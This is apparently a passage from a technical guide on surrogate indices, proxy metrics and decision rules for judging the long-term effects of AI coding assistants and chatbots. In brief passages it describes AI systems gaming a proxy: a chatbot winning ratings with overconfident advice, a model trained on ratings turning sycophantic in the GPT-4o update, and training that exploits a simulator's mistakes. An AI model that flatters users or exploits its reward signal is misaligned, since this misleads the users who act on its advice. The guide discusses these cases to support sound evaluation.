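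| Quarters of early data | Effect predicted by the index | Early effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was close to the true effect. The early effect was almost twice the true one, because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index allowed for much of this fading because the records from the other sites showed how much of an early gain in employment usually lasts. But with only one quarter of data, its estimate was far too low, and the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the true effect.

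The index did less well in a broader test. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied it to nine long-running randomized trials in development economics and compared its predictions with the actual results. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations. The paper suggests this was because some proxies were missing and the prediction models were imperfect. It did not find that the error depended on how accurately a model predicted outcomes in the past data, so an index that fits past data well can still be wrong about a new treatment.

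### What the forecast assumes

The predicted effect equals the true one only under strong assumptions. The first is that only the tool causes differences between the two groups in the new experiment. Random assignment ensures this, but the assumption fails if developers choose whether to use the assistant.

The tool must also affect the late outcome only through the proxies, a condition that statisticians call *full mediation*. In the modules example, this condition fails if the assistant makes the code depend on an outside library that later disappears, because the dependency changes neither the number of faults nor the complexity. Full mediation is especially doubtful for a tool that people keep using because, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, a permanent change continues to affect people after the early measurements end. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a method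 for this situation and tests it on two experiments at the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

Even if the proxy carries the whole effect, a hidden cause that affects both the proxy and the outcome can bias the forecast. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time on a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. A model fitted to past data will attribute some of the effect of free time to watching, so it will overestimate how much getting people to watch more helps keep them subscribed. Random assignment in the new experiment does not fix this, because the bias comes from the past data. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to allow for hidden causes.

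*Comparability* is the assumption that early measures predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the past data. It may well fail if people wrote the old modules and an AI system wrote the new ones. It can also fail because of events after the early measurements. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) warns that later investments can raise the long-term outcome, and that the index will attribute this gain to the early measures. If a company gave extra training to every team that did well in its first month with an old assistant, its records will overstate how much a good first month contributes to later results. The index will then predict too good an outcome for a new assistant that comes without the training.

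Findings of harm, like findings of benefit, may not apply to groups that differ from the one studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went beyond the evidence when they extended the CAST result from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

An evaluator usually can't check these assumptions with the data at hand. Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets described above can never show that the assumptions are false. In the job-training example, when they dropped the assumption that the training affects the late outcome only through the proxies, their prediction from six quarters of data changed from 6.1 points to a range of −18.6 to +12.4 points.

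The usual confidence interval does not include this uncertainty, and it can be narrower when the proxies are poor. If the proxies explain a share *R*² of the variation in the late outcome, the standard error of the forecast is roughly √*R*² times that of a direct measurement on the same people. Proxies that explain only 10% of the variation therefore give an interval about a third as wide as waiting for the real outcome would. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a precise forecast that proves wrong can greatly damage trust in the method.

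### A forecast with the wrong sign

The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a change improves the proxy but worsens the outcome, even though better proxy values are associated with better outcomes. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites drugs for irregular heartbeats as a notable example.

Suppose that a change to a chatbot raises its average rating by 0.4 points. In past data, each extra point went with 5 percentage points more *retention*, the share of users who are still there after six months. The forecast is

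0.4 × 5 = +2 points of retention.

But the chatbot earned its higher ratings with more confident advice, some of which later turns out badly. This drives away 3 users in every 100, whatever rating they gave at the time. The true effect is

2 − 3 = −1 point.

The past data contain no sign of this harm because the old chatbot did not cause it. More users would not help, because they would only make the company surer of the +2.

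A team can still work out how large a hidden harm would have to be to change its decision. Athey and colleagues show that if the effect that bypasses the proxies is at most *c* in either direction, and the other assumptions hold, the true effect lies within *c* of the forecast. The launch is safe as long as the hidden harm is below 2 points. People who know the product can discuss whether that is plausible more easily than whether full mediation holds exactly.

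The forecast can also have the wrong sign when the change acts only through the proxy, if it affects different people differently. Suppose half the users are loyal and will stay whatever they think of an answer, while among the other half each rating point raises retention by 10 points. The average across all users is 5 points, as before. If the change raises loyal users' ratings by 1 point and lowers the others' by 0.2, the average rating again rises by 0.4 and the forecast is again +2. But retention stays the same among loyal users and falls by 2 points among the others, so the true effect is −1. A company could discover this by forecasting each group separately, provided it can tell in advance who is loyal.

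Adding proxies can reduce the danger. Athey and colleagues describe a company that predicts purchases from clicks on its advertisements. This works while the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Time spent on the company's website helps distinguish the two cases, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave. The chatbot's company could similarly check a sample of the advice for errors.

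### Measuring the same thing early

The simplest proxy for a late outcome is an *autosurrogate*, an early measurement of the same metric. For example, retention after one week can serve as a proxy for retention after six months. Most participants at the workshop organized by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that it is often hard to find a better proxy.

The best public evidence comes from Netflix. The 95% agreement between two-week and two-month results mentioned earlier is the headline figure of a study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*. They took 200 finished tests of personalization algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with the existing ones. For each version, they used the first 14 days to predict a metric's daily average over 63 days:

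predicted average = β₀ + β₁*Y*₁ + β₂*Y*₂ + … + β₁₄*Y*₁₄,

where *Y*₁ is the metric's value on the first day, and so on. They estimated the weights β from the same users' behaviour before the test, or from another test in the same part of the product. The forecast and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

This figure makes the method look better than it is. About 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so predicting "no significant effect" every time would have been right about 79% of the time. (The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because the paper also reports that about 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, which would limit agreement to 92.5%.) The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so part of what the researchers predicted had already happened.

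The results for launches are more useful. For every 100 versions that were significantly better after 63 days, a team following the forecast would have launched 65. It would also have launched about 17 others that were not significantly better, but none that were significantly worse.

Zhang and colleagues still favour the shorter tests. At this rate of success, a company needs about one and a half times as many short tests to find the same number of improvements, but it can run up to four times as many if each lasts two weeks. Their argument depends on the company having enough good ideas to fill the extra tests and on the gains from separate changes adding up.

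In the job-training programme, early employment correctly predicted the sign of the late effect but overstated its size by a factor of nearly two. This may still fit the workshop's view, since Sigerson and colleagues note that participants mostly judged autosurrogates by whether they led to the same decision, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. An autosurrogate may be good enough for a yes-or-no launch decision, but a team that has to weigh a benefit against a licence fee also needs to know the size of the effect.

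Participants also described cases where an autosurrogate works poorly. Some metrics, such as the share of people who use a product at least once a month, have no early version in a two-week test. Rare events are also a problem because, for example, few people book a trip in any given week, so a travel site needs earlier signs that someone intends to. Early revenue can mislead when a company can raise it in ways that reduce use. Old patterns may not apply to a new product or a radical change to an existing one.

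Even then, workshop participants preferred simple alternatives. The people who decide on a launch often need to know why a forecast changed, and a model with hundreds of inputs may not show the reason. They may also have information that the model lacks, for example from interviews with users, and participants considered it appropriate to adjust the forecast for that.

### Learning from past experiments

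A surrogate index can be built from ordinary records or from the results of earlier experiments. Workshop participants preferred experiments when a company has enough of them, because hidden causes such as free time almost certainly distort the relation between proxy and outcome in ordinary records. When researchers compared several methods that use ordinary records with Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, the methods often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. However, two organizations at the workshop reported that decisions based on a surrogate index had mostly matched decisions based on the real long-term outcome, though they had few long experiments to check this against and could easily have missed a failure.

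A less obvious problem with experiments is that chance differences between groups can make early effects appear to predict late ones. Suppose a company has run a hundred experiments and plots the early effect on ratings against the late effect on retention, then uses the slope to estimate how much a rating point adds to retention. Random assignment never balances two groups perfectly. If the treatment group happens to contain more enthusiasts, who rate everything highly and rarely leave, both measured effects will be too high, and if it contains fewer, both will be too low. The plot will therefore slope upwards even if none of the changes did anything.

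This is *correlated measurement error*. A company can see it in its own data by running what Sigerson and colleagues call placebo experiments, which randomly reshuffle who counts as treated in old experiments so that every true effect is zero. The measured effects will still be strongly related.

Some algebra shows how large the bias can get. Let *s* be a change's real effect on ratings and β the retention that a rating point really produces. Let *e* and *u* be the errors that luck adds to the two measured effects:

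measured effect on ratings = *s* + *e*

measured effect on retention = β*s* + *u*.

Over many experiments, the slope of the plot approaches

(β · Var(*s*) + Cov(*e*, *u*)) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*e*)),

where Var measures how much a quantity varies and Cov how much two quantities vary together. Take β = 1. Among users in general, however, each rating point goes with 5 points of retention, because enthusiasts score high on both. Then Cov(*e*, *u*) is 5 times Var(*e*). Changes to a mature product tend to have small effects, so let Var(*s*) = 1 and Var(*e*) = 4. The slope is (1 + 20)/5 = 4.2, more than four times the true value. Running more experiments of the same size will not bring it down. With ten times as many users in each experiment, Var(*e*) would fall to 0.4, but the slope would still be 2.1.

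Splitting the experiments solves the problem without new users. The company divides the users in each experiment at random into halves A and B and measures both effects in each half. The real effect is the same in both halves, but the luck is independent. Bibaut and colleagues use this to estimate

β = average of (ratings effect in A × retention effect in B) / average of (ratings effect in A × ratings effect in B).

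An unusual number of enthusiasts in half A says nothing about half B, so over many experiments the errors cancel out of both averages. In the example, the formula gives 1/1, which is the correct value. (If the company simply plotted retention in B against ratings in A, it would get a slope of about 0.1, because the noise in A flattens the line.)

Splitting makes each measurement noisier, so it works only with many experiments. A company also needs at least as many long experiments as its index has proxies, and many companies have fewer. And the method can't predict a harm that none of the earlier changes caused.

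*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) makes fuller use of such an archive. It predicts a late effect directly from early effects and leaves individual users out of the calculation. For a new test, its method, the *Experiment Reservoir Surrogate*, finds past tests whose daily effects began with a similar pattern and uses only those to estimate how early effects relate to late ones. Suppose a new feature has an effect of +4 in its first week and +3 in its second. If the effect in past tests with a similar decline ended up at half its second-week value, the forecast is +1.5. An average over all past tests might have suggested nearly +3, because in most of them the effect hardly faded.

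Hartog and colleagues tried this on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using the effects on days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55. To imitate real use, they trained the method on the oldest 50 to 140 experiments and predicted the next 50. Its errors were smaller than those from predicting each group's outcome separately and subtracting one from the other. They also found that treatment effects followed different trends from the outcomes, which is evidence against the assumptions behind the surrogate index.

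They could not compare their method with the surrogate index because they had only daily averages, and the index requires data on individuals. Their mathematical results also assume experiments so large that chance differences between the groups of users are negligible. In practice these differences may matter, and the test on the DoorDash data does not rule that out. It compares each forecast with the effect measured on day 55 in the same groups that produced the early effects, so the same chance differences influence both. A method can therefore score well partly by predicting the influence of those differences.

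### When the proxy becomes a target

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In one workshop participant's example, changes that raised activity after 7 days in a company's past experiments also tended to raise it after 60 days. A team that wants a good 7-day result can then send everyone a notification every seven days, whether or not this raises activity after 60 days.

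Suppose that in past tests, each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 went with an extra half point on day 60. The notification raises day 7 activity by 4 points, so the forecast for day 60 is a 2-point rise. But the earlier changes brought people back by making the product more useful, while the notification brings them back by buzzing their phones, and many will look at the screen and leave. The relation held in the past tests, but it no longer holds because the team raised day 7 activity in a different way.

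Sigerson and colleagues conclude that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind as those it was learned from. An index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm, and even one used for notifications goes out of date as the notifications change. One participant thought that broader measures can work across different kinds of experiments. The two views are compatible if a measure's usefulness depends on whether the changes work through the same mechanism.

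The risk also depends on how strongly people optimize for the proxy. A team that builds one feature for unrelated reasons and then checks the proxy has little opportunity to exploit it. If the team tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best score, it will tend to pick a version whose score overstates its quality. Training an AI system on the proxy is much stronger optimization, because it reinforces anything that raises the score. OpenAI trained on thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update. Simulated hindsight is a proxy too, so a chatbot trained on it may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

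### Chatbots and coding agents

The tests described so far come from streaming, delivery, social media and aid programmes. For a chatbot, Sigerson and colleagues would test changes to the language model or its standing instructions instead of changes to a ranking algorithm. If such changes are small, the methods could carry over fairly directly, since a large chatbot company can run many randomized tests and record who comes back. The methods may be less reliable for a new model, which may well count as the sort of radical change for which workshop participants distrusted even autosurrogates.

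Some evidence suggests that comparability can fail between chatbots. In the shopping experiment, ratings predicted good purchases for only one of the two chatbots, so an index fitted to that chatbot's users would not have predicted good purchases for users of the other.

Repositories hold years of early measures and later repairs, so there is plenty of past data for predicting how a coding agent's work will turn out. But people wrote most of the older code, and the same sign can mean something different in an agent's work. Thorough comments may show that a human author took care, whereas an agent can add them to any code with almost no effort. Long randomized experiments are also scarce. A company with only three can't use them to estimate weights for five proxies, but it can use them to check an index built another way.

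Fast releases make even that check difficult. If a company wants to predict repairs over a year and gets a new version of its agent every four months, version 4 will arrive just as the first results for version 1 come in. The company can never test its index on the version it is using, but it can forecast the late effect of every version at release and compare each forecast with the result a year later. Small errors with no trend across versions 1, 2 and 3 are a reason to trust the forecast for a similar version 6. If the forecasts become more optimistic relative to the results each time, the company should stop relying on them. The comparison works only if the company keeps randomly assigning some tasks to be done without the agent.

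The safest proxies are probably those closest to the late outcome. In the experiment on C programming, the recall test right after the session was an excellent proxy for recall two days later, while the assisted programming scores would have pointed to an effect in the wrong direction. For maintenance, the time a new developer needs for the first change is a more natural proxy for the time needed for later changes than a count of warnings, because it measures the same kind of work in the same unit.

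### A checklist for accepting a proxy

1. Write down how the tool could affect the late outcome, step by step, and mark the steps that the proxy would register. A proxy that registers none of the likely harms is not worth testing further.
2. Ask the three questions by Tyler VanderWeele that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts. Could the treatment do harm that bypasses the proxy? Could the proxy and the outcome go together only because of a common cause? Could the treatment improve the proxy for some people while the proxy matters for others? "Probably not" is the answer to hope for in each case, and it remains a matter of judgement.
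3. Try the autosurrogate first, and replace it only with something that would have led to better decisions in past experiments.
4. Compare the proxy's forecasts with the results of at least one long experiment on a similar change. Look at the size of the effect as well as its sign, and don't accept a good fit to ordinary records instead.
5. If the weights come from many small experiments, run placebo experiments. If these show a strong relation, split the experiments and estimate the weights again.
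6. Calculate how large a hidden harm would reverse the decision, and ask people who know the tool whether a harm of that size is plausible.
7. Find out whether anyone has trained the AI system on the proxy or rewarded staff for raising it. If so, look for a measure that nobody has tried to raise.
8. Give the proxy an expiry date, such as the next change of model, and keep a holdout so that the real outcome eventually arrives.
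9. If the proxy fails one of these checks and the decision would be hard to undo, wait for the late outcome, or blend the forecast with whatever direct measurement is available.

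## Combining several horizons into one decision

An evaluator can measure work accurately at several horizons and still not know which option to choose. Suppose a company asks three AI assistants to write the same internal reporting program. It gives each version to some randomly chosen offices, while other offices use a hand-written program. The invented scores below show the weekly staff hours each version saves compared with the hand-written one, minus time spent on repairs.

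| Version | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | −3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | −1 |

A is the best version on day 0, C on day 30 and B on day 180. The company measured the same thing in the same way each time, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement.

### Reporting everything and dropping the clear losers

The most cautious approach is to publish all three columns without combining them. An office that needs the program for a month can then choose differently from one that will keep it for years. But a company that installs one version everywhere must still choose which one. Without an agreed rule, anyone who already prefers a version can point to the date when it scored best.

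An option can be dropped without deciding which date matters most if another option *dominates* it, meaning the other is at least as good on every date and better on at least one. For example, C would dominate a fourth version with scores of 4, 3 and −2, because C scores higher on all three dates. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each is best on one date.

The company could instead adopt a version only if it beats the hand-written program on every date, which only B does. This rule suits an organization that wants to avoid any late harm, but it would reject a version that saved 20 hours a week for five months and then added one hour a week.

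Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of dominance to early measures in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*. In over 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, the measures that detected effects most often tended to agree least with the long-term result. Zito and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of measures where improving either detection or agreement would worsen the other. This shortens the list of options, but someone still has to choose one.

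### Adding the scores up

A weighted sum always produces a ranking:

total = *w*₀ × day 0 score + *w*₃₀ × day 30 score + *w*₁₈₀ × day 180 score,

where the weights add up to 1. Technology companies call a single measure that decides whether a change has succeeded an *overall evaluation criterion*. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, recommend a weighted combination of objectives that a company can measure during a short test and believes will cause long-term success. They point out that revenue alone would encourage a search engine to fill its pages with ads. Bing therefore weighs revenue against measures of user experience. One of these is the number of sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues made a key part of the criterion because satisfied people come back more often.

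Such a criterion usually combines different measures taken at the same time, but the same arithmetic works for one measure taken at different times. With equal weights, A gets 2.33, B gets 3 and C gets 2.67, so B wins.

This result is fragile. B's total is 3 whatever the weights, so the others win as soon as they exceed 3. If day 0 and day 30 always have equal weights, the best version depends on the weight of day 180 as follows:

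| Weight on day 180 | Best version |
|---|---|
| Above 27% | B |
| 20% to 27% | C |
| Below 20% | A |

Equal weighting gives day 180 a weight of 33%, so reducing it by just over 6 percentage points changes the winner. Moving 7 points from day 180 to day 0 makes A the winner, while moving them to day 30 makes C the winner. People who agree that the three dates are "about equally important" could therefore choose any of the three versions.

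Measurement error makes the ranking even less certain. If each score has an independent standard error of 1, B's lead of 0.33 over C has a standard error of 0.82, so it could easily be due to chance.

The company can make the weights less arbitrary by deriving them from how long it expects to use the program. Because the scores are hours per week, it can add up the hours saved over that period. If the scores change in a straight line between measurements, A has saved the most in total until day 37, C from then until day 120, and B after that. Over the full 180 days, this is equivalent to weighting the three scores at 8%, 50% and 42%. Day 0 gets little weight because A's large early advantage is brief. People at the company may still disagree about discounting or about whose hours count, but much of the argument is now about how long the program will stay in use, which is a question of fact.

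Weighted sums have other drawbacks. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) note in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that a good overall criterion usually requires long research and strong agreement within an organization. One criterion may not suit every part of a large company, and a complicated one can make it impossible for experimenters to understand their own results.

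A weighted sum also lets a large gain on one date offset serious harm on another. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, A would win even if its day 180 score were −10.

### Setting a limit on late harm

A *guardrail* prevents this by limiting how far one measure may worsen, however much the others improve. Suppose the company rejects any version that scores below −2 on day 180 and then picks the remaining version with the highest score on day 0. This rules out A, and C beats B by 5 to 3. The exact limit matters less here than the exact weights did, since C wins with any limit above −3 and up to −1. A stricter limit would leave only B.

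Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the example of passenger safety on a cruise ship, which nobody should give up for better food or lighting. They describe a guardrail as equivalent to a very high weight, but the two can lead to different choices unless every option that meets the limit is equally safe. In the example of options B and C, a very high weight on day 180 favours B, which has the best late score. A guardrail favours C because C's late score is acceptable and further improvement on day 180 doesn't count. A weight suits a company that would give up some early benefit for a better late result, while a guardrail suits one that only needs the late result to be tolerable.

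Schultzberg and colleagues at Spotify recommend releasing a change only if at least one success measure improves and every guardrail holds. In one of their examples, a change is meant to increase the time people spend on music, and the guardrail is the time they spend on podcasts. The guardrail holds only if the test shows that podcast time has not fallen by more than a set margin. This is a non-inferiority test, like the one in the MASAI breast-screening trial.

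Requiring only that a test find no significant harm would be much weaker, because a small test rarely finds any. Suppose C's score of −1 on day 180 has a standard error of 1. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about −2.6, so the company has not shown that C stays above −2. Under Spotify's kind of guardrail, the company would have to choose B or collect more data. If the estimate stayed at −1, it would need about 2.7 times as many offices to show that C meets the limit.

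Adding guardrails does not require a stricter significance threshold for each one, because a harmful change has to pass all of them. But it makes good changes more likely to fail. If a good change has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, one for success and two for guardrails, its chance of passing all three is only 51%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend planning for a higher chance of passing each test. In this case, about 93% per test would keep the overall chance at 80% or more, but achieving that requires a larger experiment.

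### Blending a forecast with a direct estimate

The company may have to decide before the day 180 scores exist. It may still have two imperfect estimates of the effect at day 180, such as a direct estimate from a few offices that started early and a forecast from a surrogate index. Suppose the direct estimate is +1 with a standard error of 4, and the forecast is +3 with a standard error of 2.

If their errors are independent, the most precise average weights each estimate by 1 divided by its squared standard error. These values are 1/16 and 1/4, which give weights of 0.2 and 0.8:

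0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = +2.6.

The blend has a standard error of about 1.8, smaller than that of either estimate. Its 95% confidence interval still runs from −0.9 to +6.1, so the company can't rule out a small harm later on.

The errors may not be independent if both estimates come partly from the same offices. An office with unusually capable staff could make both too high. Let *c* be the covariance of the two errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard errors. The best weight for the direct estimate is then

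(2² − *c*) / (4² + 2² − 2*c*).

With a correlation of 0.25, *c* is 2 and the weight on the direct estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.125. With a correlation of 0.5, *c* is 4 and the weight is zero, because the direct estimate adds nothing to the forecast. If the company ignored the 0.5 correlation and kept the weights at 0.2 and 0.8, it would report a standard error of 1.8 when the real one was 2.1.

The calculation also assumes that the forecast's standard error covers every source of error. A proxy can mislead in ways that no standard error reflects, as it did with the heart drugs in CAST. If a company's past forecasts had typically missed by 4 instead of 2, the two estimates should get equal weight, and the blend would be +2.

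Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, developed a more elaborate method for Netflix. It combines the estimated effect on a proxy, *P*, with the directly measured effect on the outcome the company cares about, *Y*:

blend = *a* × *P* + (1 − *a*) × *Y*.

The method chooses *a* to maximize the expected total improvement in *Y* from the changes the company launches. It accounts for how noisy the two estimates are, how correlated their errors are, and how correlated the true effects on the proxy and the outcome have been in past experiments.

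In Chou's application, the proxy was clicks and the outcome was plays. Across 15 tests with 50 new versions, about 60% of the versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. The best weights therefore depended on the size of the test:

| Users per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (median) | 52% | 48% |
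| 25 million (largest) | About 10% | About 90% |

Larger tests do not fix a proxy's flaws. In Chou's simulations of changes with no effect on the real outcome, deciding by the proxy alone usually led to more false launches as the tests grew, because a larger test is better at detecting a real effect on the proxy, even one that is irrelevant to the outcome. With the blend, false launches became rarer as the weight moved to the direct measure.

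Netflix observed clicks and plays in the same tests, so this study does not show how well blending works for outcomes that arrive months later. The principle should still apply, though, and a company can rely mainly on a forecast at launch, then give more weight to measured results from a holdout as they come in.

### Waiting or revising later

The company could also postpone the decision. Suppose a launch that turns out to be harmful would cost 100, waiting for a conclusive result would cost 10, and the chance of a reversal is *p*. Launching now has an expected cost of 100*p*, so waiting is better when

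100*p* > 10, or *p* > 10%.

A late result is rarely conclusive. Suppose the test detects 80% of reversals but wrongly flags 5% of good tools, and that giving up a good tool loses 40. Waiting is then worthwhile when 80*p* − 2(1 − *p*) exceeds 10, which raises the threshold to about 15%.

Reversals seem to be uncommon for ordinary product changes, so this calculation will often favour launching. Waiting makes more sense for the kinds of change that reverse more often. It also helps when the options are nearly equal and delay does little harm, the general result of the mathematical models in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026).

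Whether the company should wait for a conclusive result can depend on how reversible the harm is. If it can withdraw a harmful tool quickly and limit the loss to 30, waiting is worthwhile only when *p* is above 33%. If the harm is permanent and would cost 1,000, the threshold falls to 1%. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment *quasi-option value*, an idea the OECD traces to work published in 1974. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, quasi-option value can't exceed the value of the information itself when the choice is between acting fully and not acting. For example, with a 5% chance of losing 100, a company that would otherwise launch should pay no more than 5 to wait.

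A launch is often only partly reversible. When the GPT-4o update proved sycophantic, OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. An assessment of how reversible a launch is should include any resulting harm as well as the work of switching back.

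Releasing the tool with a holdout is often a good compromise. Suppose it costs 1 to keep a tenth of the offices on the hand-written program, and that comparing them with the others reveals any reversal early enough to limit the loss to 40. Suppose also that without a holdout the company would notice too late and lose the full 100. The expected costs are

launch everywhere: 100*p*

launch with a holdout: 1 + 40*p*

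wait: 10.

The holdout costs the least when *p* is between 1.7% and 22.5%. At 10%, it costs 5, while launching everywhere and waiting each cost 10. Real holdouts can cost much more, but the participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought that at least some long experiments were often worth the expense.

Deciding now and revising later can be the best policy or a poor one, depending on the review dates. Suppose the company in the example can switch versions for free and keeps all three running in a few offices so that it can go on comparing them. If it reviews its choice only on days 30 and 180, it will use A for the first month and C for the next five, saving about 54 hours per office over the 180 days. Using B throughout would save 77 hours. Adding a review on day 60, as C falls below B, would raise the company's saving from 54 hours to 88.

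### Testing a rule on past experiments

A company with many past experiments can use them to check how well different decision rules would have worked. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) apply each rule to past tests and add up the improvement in the desired outcome from the versions the company would have launched under that rule.

Adding up the measured effects would overstate the benefit of every rule, because the version that looks best has often benefited from chance. To avoid this problem, called the *winner's curse*, Chou and colleagues split the users in each test into parts, much as a company can when estimating the weights of proxies. They choose the winner using all parts but one, measure its effect in the remaining part, and repeat this for every part.

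In 123 Netflix tests, this method suggested that a new rule would have produced about 33% more improvement than the existing one. The evidence was modest, with *p*-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but the change was easy to make and Netflix adopted it. One of the two new rules had looked far better than the other without the split, but they were about equally good once it was used.

An evaluator of AI tools could use the same method to compare a guardrail with a weighted sum, if the old experiments include late outcomes. The comparison would show which rule best achieves a given goal, but people have to agree on the goal first.

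### What to report

A report that combines several horizons should give the result at each one, with its uncertainty, and say which results are forecasts. It should also state and justify the weights or limits. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that without an explicit rule, teams may apply different standards, and a company can't control how often it launches something harmful.

The report should name the people who chose the rule and state whether they chose it before seeing the results. In the example, the manager who wants the program this week and the staff who will repair it next year could each defend different weights, so readers should know if only the manager was consulted. Sigerson and colleagues note that launch decisions depend partly on costs and benefits outside the measured results, so the report should list any that influenced the choice.

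Finally, the report should show whether the verdict survives other reasonable choices. For the three versions of the reporting program, the evaluator could present this table:

| Rule | Best version |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | B |
| 25% weight on day 180, the rest shared equally | C |
| At least −2 on day 180, then best on day 0 | C |
| The same limit, with proof required and a standard error of 1 | B |
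| Most hours saved over 30 days | A |
| Most hours saved over 90 days | C |
| Most hours saved over 180 days | B |

A is best only if the company cares little about what happens after the first month. For longer use, the choice between B and C depends mainly on whether the program will be used for more than about four months. "B is best if we keep the program for longer than 120 days" is a more useful verdict than "B scored 3.0 and C scored 2.7", because the company can check the condition against its own plans.
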